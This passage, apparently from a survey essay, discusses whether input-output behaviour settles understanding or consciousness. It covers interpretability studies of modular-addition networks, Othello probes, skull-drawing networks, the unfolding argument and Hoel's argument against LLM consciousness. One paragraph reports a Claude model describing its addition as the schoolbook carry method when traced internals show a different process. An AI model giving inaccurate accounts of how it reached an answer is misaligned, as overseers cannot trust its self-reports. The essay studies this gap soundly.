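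Some drop is inevitable. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time, and with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions that it sometimes got right. Trying each question once cannot distinguish the first kind, where the model's mapping makes a wrong answer almost certain, from the second, where it divides the probability between right and wrong answers.

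Models' results could differ greatly between similar questions. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had errors on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models usually have the necessary ability but do not use it consistently. This explanation fits the questions on which a model's answers vary. Where models from different companies repeatedly fail on the same question, another possibility is that they all lack something that this version requires.

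The study does not show that people are more consistent than models, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat questions or answer the variants. On single tries at one question from each family, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

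The kinds of mistake differed more clearly. Across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, where models almost always succeeded. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks models did worst at, and about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misjudging an image. A short test for people can safely leave out questions that nearly everyone gets right, but some of those questions may reveal a fault in a language model. Finding them takes either much more testing or some knowledge of how the model works.

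## Looking inside: mechanistic explanation and neural networks, 2000 to 2026

Philosophers of science call an account of how something works a mechanistic explanation. In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described this kind of explanation with examples from biology. In one example, a neuron signals to its neighbour by releasing molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to the neighbour's receptors. To explain the signal, a biologist names the things involved, says what each does, and shows how their arrangement makes one step lead to the next. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) argue that research on the inner workings of artificial neural networks takes the same approach.

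In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver used this idea to distinguish models that explain from models that only describe. In one of their examples, someone wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up until the fingers suddenly switch to moving towards and away from each other. A well-known equation predicts the switch, but Kaplan and Craver call it a description because its variables stand for the movements of the fingers and not for anything in the nervous system that moves them. They require at least some of an explanatory model's variables to correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the relations among those variables to correspond to causal relations among the parts. An input-output mapping fails this requirement because it has no variables for anything between input and output. Centaur fails it as a theory of people because nobody has matched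 its parameters to anything in a person's head.

Gualtiero Piccinini applied the same approach to computation. In his view, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of turning some states into others according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. Electronics and gears can therefore carry out the same computation. Block's bucket of water carries out none, even if someone can match its states to a machine table afterwards, because it has no parts with the function of following the rule.

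A mechanistic explanation supports predictions that a mapping does not. Suppose someone interferes with the odd-or-even machines while they process a 64-bit string. Reversing the flipping machine's stored bit makes its answer wrong, whatever the string. Reversing one cell of the giant table makes one answer out of 2^64 wrong. In the machine that counts the 1s, reversing the lowest digit of the binary count also makes the answer wrong, but reversing the next digit changes the count by 2 and leaves the answer right. All three machines have the same mapping, so we cannot predict these differences from the mapping alone. Knowing the mechanism also helps with repairs and with identifying the untried inputs most likely to reveal a fault.

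### Probes, interventions and circuits

When a neural network processes an input, each layer of artificial neurons produces a list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine how the activations in one layer produce those in the next. Researchers can record every activation and change any weight, which nobody can do with a living brain. But they cannot tell from a list of thousands of numbers what any of them are for.

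A probe is a small separate model trained to detect some property of the input from the activations. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the property as present if the total is positive (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The first linear probes of the model trained on Othello moves did badly at telling black discs from white ones, so the researchers had to use a more complicated kind. Other researchers then trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these succeeded almost perfectly because the model represented the board by player instead of by colour.

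A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing an activation or weight and observing what follows, which is called intervening. Beckmann and Queloz repeat an analogy about a crow that listens to people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves itself. Someone then finds seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. If moving a seed makes the crow call a move that is legal only in the new position, the crow must be using the seeds. Researchers did the equivalent with the Othello model by changing its internal record of a disc, and it produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

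Researchers look for a circuit when they want to know how several components work together. One simple circuit completes repeated phrases. When a text contains "Michael Jordan", one component marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a component in a later layer finds the marked word and raises the probability of "Jordan". The circuit also completes repeated sequences of random words, so it does not depend on having memorised the name. The evidence for a circuit may not rule out all the alternatives.

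### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to store all the answers in a table and to test every case, so researchers can compare methods without guessing about untried inputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. Transformers are the type of network used in most language models. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 for testing. The network soon got all the training sums right but most of the others wrong, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy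 on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle with 113 equally spaced points, so that adding a number means turning through an angle. The method has three steps:

1. The network converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
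2. It combines them using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle returns to the same point.

On a single circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1, so a small error could reverse their order. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, 21 scores almost as high as 13 on the first circle. But if all five circles count equally, 13 totals 5 and 21 totals about 1.4, because 21 scores below zero on two of the other circles.

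Some of the evidence for this account comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with ones calculated from the formula in the third step also improved its performance on the test sums.

They then repeated such removals at different stages of training. The trigonometric circuit developed gradually while test results were still poor. Test accuracy jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. A tester who saw only the network's answers would have thought, for most of that time, that it was learning nothing new.

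*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a different kind of network, an image-generating model trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers, also relies on trigonometric identities.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that have stopped memorising can still differ in the procedure they have learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used the method just described, which they call the Clock, while others used a different one, the Pizza.

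On an ordinary clock face, the Clock method adds 8 and 6 by turning through 8 hours, then 6 more, and stopping at 2. The Pizza method finds the midpoint of the straight line from 8 to 6. This midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7. Other pairs that add up to 2 on a clock, such as 9 and 5 or 1 and 1, also have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line.

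The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The scores for a possible answer *c* reflect this:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on a circle. Using several circles solves this problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

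Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design could determine which method it learned. The Clock requires multiplying values derived from the two inputs. A transformer can do this through attention, its process for drawing information from other positions in the text. The Pizza requires only absolute values, and networks with fixed attention tended to use it. Many networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

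A Clock network and a Pizza network that both get all 3,481 sums right are input-output equivalent if only the final answer counts as the output, but not if the scores count too. The networks also respond differently to the same intervention. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but three circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4% right. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% right, and its mistakes depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts.

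*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. This need not conflict with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because whether two procedures count as the same depends on how much detail the description includes, as it did with the two versions of Euclid's method.

### 36 plus 59

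Some large language models also use circles to do ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add them with a version of the Clock.

In March 2025, Anthropic published research tracing how one of its Claude models answers particular questions. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model adds 36 and 59 by combining several partial results from parallel pathways. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third determines that its last two digits are 95. The first two results would be enough, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

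When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That is a good explanation of how to do the sum, but it does not describe the process the researchers found. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, while its own method of adding developed separately during training. Newell and Simon could use people's remarks as clues to how they solved puzzles, but this case shows that a model's remarks need checking against its internal workings.

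The tracing method also doesn't show why the model attends to certain words. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed when they draw the circuit. The circuit therefore shows only how information affects the answer once the model has attended to those words.

### Two networks, one skull

Testing more inputs can expose some internal differences. The network that had memorised its training sums gave the same answers as the finished network on those sums, but different answers on most others. Networks that differ internally but agree on every input make a stronger case against the view that the input-output mapping settles what a system understands.

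In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose whole input-output mapping can be seen at once. Each network receives the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. One network, which produces a picture of a skull, was bred over many generations on the website Picbreeder. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation.

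Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights and using the standard method of making small adjustments that reduce its errors. It learned to draw the same skull. The two networks match on every pixel, though in principle they could differ between pixels.

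Each neuron also gives one value per pixel, so the researchers could draw its output as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons deal with features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained network, the pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the face match only at the output.

Varying one weight in the bred network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made it wink, whereas varying weights in the trained network distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. The researchers chose which of these tests to print, but they aimed for typical ones and released the full set. Changing one weight at a time might have missed some order in the trained network, so they also changed many at once in random directions, and found the same contrast.

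Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bred network understands that the skull is symmetrical and that the trained one is an impostor. The experiment clearly shows that one network uses the same information for both sides of the face and the other does not. Calling this understanding assumes a model-based account of understanding, since both networks draw the skull equally well. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the trained network would be worse at learning to draw new faces, which is plausible, but they did not train either network on a new face. The comparison does not establish what caused the difference. The bred network's ancestors drew symmetrical images long before they drew anything like a skull, and people had chosen them at every step.

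Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the same kind of difference mathematically. They study networks with two layers of weights, in which the output is

*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

In the simplest case, each layer multiplies by one number. A network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output for every input as one that multiplies by 0.5 and then by 12. With more neurons, many more sets of weights give the same outputs, because the second layer can undo any reversible transformation added after the first. Braun and colleagues chose weights that kept the outputs the same but made the hidden activity for a set of items form an elephant when plotted.

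Their analysis distinguishes networks that produce the same outputs only on the training data from those that do so on every possible input. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the data do not determine how a network should respond to such variation, so networks that agree on the data can disagree on new inputs. But even networks that agree on every possible input can have almost any pattern of hidden activity.

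Noise in the weights reduces this freedom, but random noise in the inputs does not, because the effect of input noise depends only on the overall mapping. Adding 0.1 to each weight in the simple example makes the network with weights 2 and 3 multiply by 6.51 instead of 6, while the one with weights 0.5 and 12 multiplies by 7.26. Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least affected by noise in their weights share one pattern of similarities among their hidden responses, and that the task determines this pattern. Good performance on new data does not impose any such pattern.

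They also rearranged the hidden activity of a more realistic network, one that recognises handwritten digits, so that its activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still classified every training image as before. Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output unchanged for every input. So researchers who find similar activity in a brain and a network cannot assume that the two compute the same function, or infer from different activity that they compute different ones.

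### Three tiers of understanding

If internal workings matter to understanding, we need an account of which ones matter. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of internal structure.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which a single thing appears. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of a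 changing situation, as the Othello model does. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact circuit that produces them all, as in the network that adds modulo 113.

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to argue against the view that language models approximate Block's lookup table. The addition network supports their argument well, since it began by memorising answers and ended by calculating them. Whether it understands addition is less certain. It has one input for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot receive the number 113. Its circuit uses trigonometric identities, but nothing in the network represents those identities as general truths. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallized" and contrast it with the fluid ability to discover a principle in a new kind of problem. Someone who thinks understanding a principle requires being able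 to apply it elsewhere would say the network has a correct method but no understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz also answer a sceptic who doubts that the Othello model represents the board. The sceptic points out that a suitable probe could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody says that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply that simple linear probes can read the board, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, and that changing the board representation changes the moves. The last point has the best support, because they have not shown that the model uses the spatial arrangement. But changing the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too. Interventions show that the Othello model uses its record of the board, but we need a theory of understanding to explain why using such a record is enough for understanding.

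Another sceptical response accepts that language models have internal mechanisms but denies that these are the right sort. Kumar and colleagues describe the Othello model and Claude's addition as collections of local rules. One of the Othello rules applies only if squares B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played on A4. They also report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three tries, but answered 10 every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-3 apparently used different processes for the same sum depending on the objects. GPT-4 gets both right, but this does not show whether it has one process for adding or enough separate ones to cover both cases.

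Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that range from memorised text to general principles and often work in parallel. In one case they cite, a model had a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises were implausible. In another, researchers removed weights that mattered only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting memorised text, while its logical reasoning stayed largely intact.

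Some evidence, however, suggests that a language model can use one mechanism for addition across subjects instead of separate rules for each. The interpretability company Goodfire found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 using the same mechanism it uses for numbers, and converts the result to February. Whether a model works from principles may therefore depend on the task, and a general verdict on language models would hide this.

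### The wider profile

A behaviourist can accept all these experiments and point out that researchers detected the internal differences by observing outputs. They deleted circles and watched the answers, or changed weights and looked at the picture. Perhaps, then, internal differences matter only because they affect what a system would do after damage or further training. The relevant mapping would be *g*(*x*, *m*), the output for input *x* after a modification *m*, which is wider than *f*(*x*), the output for *x* in the unmodified system. The two skull networks have the same *f* but different *g*.

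This reply works well for systems that learn in use. Kumar and colleagues compare their networks to two students who both excel in a mathematics olympiad, though only one later discovers anything new. But lessons and later problems are inputs, so the students' full input-output profiles differ, and a behaviourist can say so without examining either student's internal workings.

By contrast, how a network with fixed weights would behave after further training depends on the training method as well as on the network. One would have to say which method counts, and the network's own behaviour does not settle that.

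Damage raises a more serious difficulty, because one must specify the modifications. The flipping machine has a stored bit that one can reverse, but the giant table has no such bit. "Keep only one circle" makes sense for a network that adds on circles. To write down *g* for a system, someone must first identify its parts and how they can change. A complete *g*, covering every part and every combination of changes, would amount to a causal description of the mechanism. The behaviourist would then have accepted that internal organisation matters, but under another name. Block said much the same of Dennett's ban on exponential search.

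The behaviourist could limit the list to modifications that mention no particular part, such as adding a certain amount of random noise to all the weights. In the simple networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, resistance to such noise reveals something about the inside that the ordinary mapping does not. But even among the most resistant networks, the hidden activity can differ by a rotation or reflection, so this wider profile does not fix everything inside either. The remaining differences may well be ones that nobody would think relevant to understanding.

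It is also doubtful that a system's behaviour after damage is part of what its understanding consists in. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of the flipping machine's stored bit and takes a majority vote at the end. It still answers correctly if someone reverses one copy, so its wider profile differs from the original's. It is more reliable, but it has no better grasp of odd and even. Similarly, the fact that a small stroke in the wrong place would destroy a woman's ability to add does not mean she understands addition any less. Behaviour after damage can still be excellent evidence of how a system works.

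People who think that mechanisms matter must also say which internal differences affect understanding, since not all of them plausibly do. Clock and Pizza networks use different procedures for addition and fail differently when researchers remove their circles, but it would be strange to say that the Clock network understands addition and the Pizza network does not. Kumar and colleagues emphasize whether a network reuses the same information, while Beckmann and Queloz emphasize whether it replaces many facts with one principle. By either standard, the two networks are about equal, and both rank well above a table of 3,481 sums.

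## Same mapping, different consciousness? The unfolding argument, 2019 to 2026

The difference between Clock and Pizza networks seems irrelevant to understanding. But according to some theories of consciousness, two systems with the same input-output mapping could differ in that one has experiences and the other has none, even though both would give the same answer to every question, including questions about what they feel. Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether anything could count as evidence for such a theory.

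The best known is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, rather than from findings about the brain, and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. One of these features is that an experience is unified, so the system's parts must affect one another as a whole. The theory measures this with Φ (phi), which is roughly the amount of influence among the parts that would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest point. According to the theory, a system with a Φ of zero has no experience.

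Φ is always zero in a feed-forward system, where signals run only from input to output. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of the theory, says this is because nothing inside such a system affects its input layer, and its output layer affects nothing inside the system. In a recurrent system, signals loop back, so Φ can be above zero. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory also requires loops. On his view, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and a person sees something only when signals from higher areas return to lower ones.

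Defenders of integrated information theory accept that behaviour would not reveal whether a system is conscious. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, an unconscious feed-forward system could produce any behaviour that a conscious recurrent system produces.

### Unfolding a loop

The bit-flipping machine contains a loop, because the new value of its stored bit depends on the old one. An engineer could unfold the loop, much as McDermott unrolled a program's loop, by connecting 64 copies of the flipping step in a chain. Each copy receives one bit of the string and passes its result to the next, so no signal returns to an earlier copy. For 64-bit strings, the chain gives the same answers as the original machine. It is far smaller than the giant table, but it can't process a 65th bit.

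Recurrent neural networks unfold in the same way. Unfolding one requires a copy of every neuron for each step (*The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, 2026).

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turned this into an argument against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. *The Unfolding Argument* has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on what people report about their experience.
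2. For every recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot use internal measurements to decide in advance which systems are conscious, because they are still trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

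Suppose a theory implies that a recurrent system is conscious and that a feed-forward system with the same input-output mapping is not. Any report from the recurrent system that supports the theory will also come from the feed-forward system, where it counts against the theory. If defenders believe the feed-forward system's reports, they must accept that the theory is false, and if they don't, their only reason is the theory itself, so no experiment could show that they were wrong. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

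They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that replaces the recurrent part of a brain that processes sound. The implant is feed-forward but sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. Afterwards, the patient still says that the rain sounds like music, follows conversations, and gets the same results as before in every hearing test.

Conversely, engineers can make Φ as high as they like without changing a feed-forward network's outputs. They can do this by adding a highly recurrent device, followed by a second network that exactly undoes the device's effect. With a suitable device, they could build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

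Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good sign of consciousness in people. Networks with loops usually need fewer neurons, and the skull limits the brain's size, so a waking brain may have a high Φ simply because it is processing information efficiently.

### The defenders' replies

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object that the argument also counts against functionalist theories, which Doerig and colleagues had meant to spare. One such theory is the global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward network can do this too, if each layer copies the information to the next. But a lookup table could give the same outputs without making anything available to other processes, so the four premises also count against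 the workspace theory.

The critics of integrated information theory answered that if researchers define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues reply that the table and the workspace use different algorithms and share only their behaviour, so treating them as the same would be behaviourism. They are right that the argument also applies to functionalism, at least if functionalism is about internal organisation. But this doesn't show which premise is false, and someone could conclude instead that all these theories are untestable.

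Usher and colleagues reject the restrictions on evidence. A researcher can infer that an alert person looking straight at a bright picture sees it, without asking her, because he knows that he would see it and that her brain is much like his. Researchers could also test whether loops matter by disrupting them in their own brains with magnetic pulses and noticing whether their experience changes, and they could interpret the result without assuming the theory. Anatomy also provides evidence, since the cerebellum computes in a largely feed-forward way and seems to play no particular role in human consciousness. Usher and colleagues therefore recommend testing theories on people and leaving very different systems for later.

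In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) had already argued against relying on private experience. They say that science needs measurements, and that scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that if consciousness has no effect on what people report, nobody can trust reports about experience, including those from which integrated information theory takes its starting points.

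The experiment with magnetic pulses could provide evidence that loops matter in human brains. But disrupting a loop also changes the signals it sends elsewhere, so the result would also fit a theory on which only the loop's function matters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need something like the hearing implant, which removes the loops but preserves the signals. Trying the implant on themselves would not help, because their memory, judgement and speech would receive the same signals as before, and they would believe their hearing was unchanged whether or not it was. That leaves an argument from similarity, which is reasonable but gets weaker as systems become less like people.

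Another objection is to the second premise. In a talk summarized in World Wide's *Functional Equivalence*, Usher suggests that recurrent and feed-forward networks may be equivalent only for static functions. Step-by-step unfolding works exactly for a machine that runs in discrete steps over a fixed period. It is less clear that unfolding works for a brain, which operates continuously and changes as it learns.

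### Three systems with the same outputs

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Kanai and Ma (2026), uses a small example to show what unfolding leaves out. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's states by the outputs that would follow each possible series of inputs, much as Moore did. Under that definition, a recurrent system, its unfolded twin and a complete table of outputs all have the same structure. They now think the definition is too coarse for consciousness.

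Their target system has two stored bits, *x* and *y*, and receives one input bit at each step. The new *x* is the old *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is *x*. If both bits start at 0 and every input is 1, the system runs as follows:

| Step | Input | *x* (output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
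| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three machines could reproduce these outputs. The first has two registers that it rewrites at each step. The second is an unfolded version of the first, with a separate pair of parts for each step, up to some fixed number of steps. The third stores the right output for every input history. Within that limit, all three match the target's outputs for any inputs, but they respond differently when someone interferes with *y*.

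| | Two registers | Unfolded twin | Output table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal outputs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| What stores *y* | one register | a different part at each step | nothing |
| Setting *y* to 0 once, after step 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no equivalent |
| Holding *y* at 0 throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, by fixing one part | 0, 0, 0, 0, by fixing three parts | no equivalent |

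The two-register machine shares the target's outputs, its internal steps and its lasting parts. The twin shares the outputs and the steps, but no single part of it stores *y* from one step to the next. The table shares only the outputs. (A recording of one run would share even less, because it would give the wrong outputs as soon as the inputs changed.)

Kanai and Ma argue that matching outputs is not enough, because theories of consciousness refer to features such as loops, self-monitoring and making information widely available, and outputs alone do not show whether a system has any of these. They therefore also compare how systems respond to internal changes and what researchers would find by measuring the parts. This resembles the wider mapping *g*(*x*, *m*), except that they allow only changes and measurements that fit the system's own organisation. They conclude that if consciousness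 depends on this organisation, anything with the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even a computer simulation.

Kanai and Ma say that the unfolding argument no longer holds here, but the example answers only part of it. Doerig and colleagues already accept that internal measurements can tell the twins apart. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact pair with Φ values of 0.28 bits and zero. The remaining problem is to find evidence that the internal difference affects experience. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having one lasting register instead of several temporary parts matters to consciousness.

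Others think that even the same causal organisation would not be enough for consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that consciousness requires metabolism, through which a living thing maintains itself and so has a stake in its own future. Kanai and Ma would include metabolism in the comparison if it mattered, but they ask those who think it does to say what it contributes. This view would also face the problem that Doerig and colleagues raised, since a system without metabolism could give all the same reports.

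### From substitutes to language models

Language models are already close to unfolded systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), signals pass through the layers of a typical model once per token, and the only loop is through the text the model has already produced. Theories that require loops among a system's internal parts therefore imply that such models are not conscious.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wanted a proof that did not depend on any one theory. He had already generalised the unfolding argument with Johannes Kleiner in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), which allows researchers to substitute any system with the same outputs, whether or not it is feed-forward. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) applies this method to language models:

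1. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's outputs.
2. A theory that counts a lookup table as conscious could do so only because of the table's outputs. Its predictions would then rest on the same evidence as the test, so it could never fail. Hoel calls such a theory trivial and assumes that it is false.
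3. A non-trivial theory that counts a language model as conscious must therefore rely on some property that the model has and the table lacks.
4. Researchers could in principle replace the model with a very wide network that has a single hidden layer, and that network with a table, while keeping the outputs the same.
5. Somewhere along this chain, the theory's prediction would change while the evidence from outputs stayed the same. Hoel takes this mismatch to falsify the theory.
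6. No theory that is both non-trivial and unfalsified can therefore count the language model as conscious, so the model is not conscious.

The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could observe the table's outputs. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Hoel replies that if a machine would refute general relativity, it would be a problem for the theory even if it were too big to build. That is a fair answer if the argument is about what is possible in principle, but it means that Hoel cannot exempt people from the argument merely because nobody could build a table for them.

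Step 5 has a more serious problem. Suppose a theory counts the language model as conscious and the table as unconscious. Hoel says the table's outputs falsify this theory, because they are just as good a sign of consciousness as the model's. But he also holds that the table is not conscious. If he is right, the theory is correct about the table, and the outputs are misleading. Hoel could answer that without evidence from outputs, there is no particular reason to think that language models are conscious. That is a much weaker conclusion than a disproof of their consciousness.

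The final step, that a system must be unconscious if no falsifiable theory counts it as conscious, is also open to doubt. The blogger jackmastermind rejects it in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, imagining medieval scientists who agree to call anything that looks like water "water". They make ethanol, which looks like water but is not H2O, and announce that water cannot be H2O. Their mistake is to treat a rough sign of water as the test that every theory of water has to pass, and outputs may be a similarly rough sign of consciousness.

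Hoel thinks his argument does not apply to people because they keep learning. A language model with fixed weights must receive the whole conversation again before each reply, whereas a person receives only the latest remark and remembers the rest. A fixed lookup table cannot replace a learning system in experiments that test for learning, so Hoel suggests that consciousness may require continual learning. He does not claim that learning is sufficient, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

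However, Block's conversational table also receives one remark at a time. It keeps track of its place in the tree, so it can answer the same remark differently. If keeping track of a place counts as learning, learning doesn't distinguish people from a table that covers every possible lifetime. If it doesn't count, such a table could replace a learning person without changing any outputs, and Hoel's argument would apply to people too. Hoel acknowledges that he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a learning system.

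### Consciousness and understanding

The unfolding argument applies in part to understanding. If outputs are the only evidence, no test can support a theory on which one system understands something and another with the same full input-output profile does not. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can easily accept this and say that both systems understand equally well. It is harder to accept that both are equally conscious, because the experience of hearing rain does not seem to be just an ability.

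First-person evidence is weaker for understanding than for consciousness. Students often feel that they understand a subject until an exam shows that they don't, but it is hard to imagine a test showing someone that they had not been in pain.

Unfolding a system also matters less on a model-based account of understanding than in integrated information theory. The theory puts the chain of 64 copies in the same class as a feed-forward lookup table, since both have a Φ of zero. A model-based account groups the chain with the flipping machine, because both work out the answer by keeping a running tally. It is hard to see why understanding would require the tally to stay in one component.

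Hoel's argument does not transfer well to understanding either. He rejects theories based on outputs alone because they can never conflict with the evidence. But an ability-based account of understanding can lead to a false prediction about a particular machine, since a machine that passes a test may fail on untried inputs. In *dont dethrone consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel accepts that the kind of intelligence benchmarks measure can occur to some degree without consciousness. A language model without experience could therefore understand things, unless understanding requires experience, as some philosophers hold.

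## Whether evidence from inside identifies one mechanism, 1988 to 2026

To say that a system runs a particular algorithm is to match its physical states to the algorithm's steps. Block's bucket of water showed that someone can invent a match after the event, and that such a match means nothing. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam went further and turned against the functionalism he had once proposed. He claimed that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. His proof covers automata that take no inputs. If the proof works, a rock implements every such automaton, and looking inside a system cannot single out one as the automaton it runs.

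### The rock and the wall

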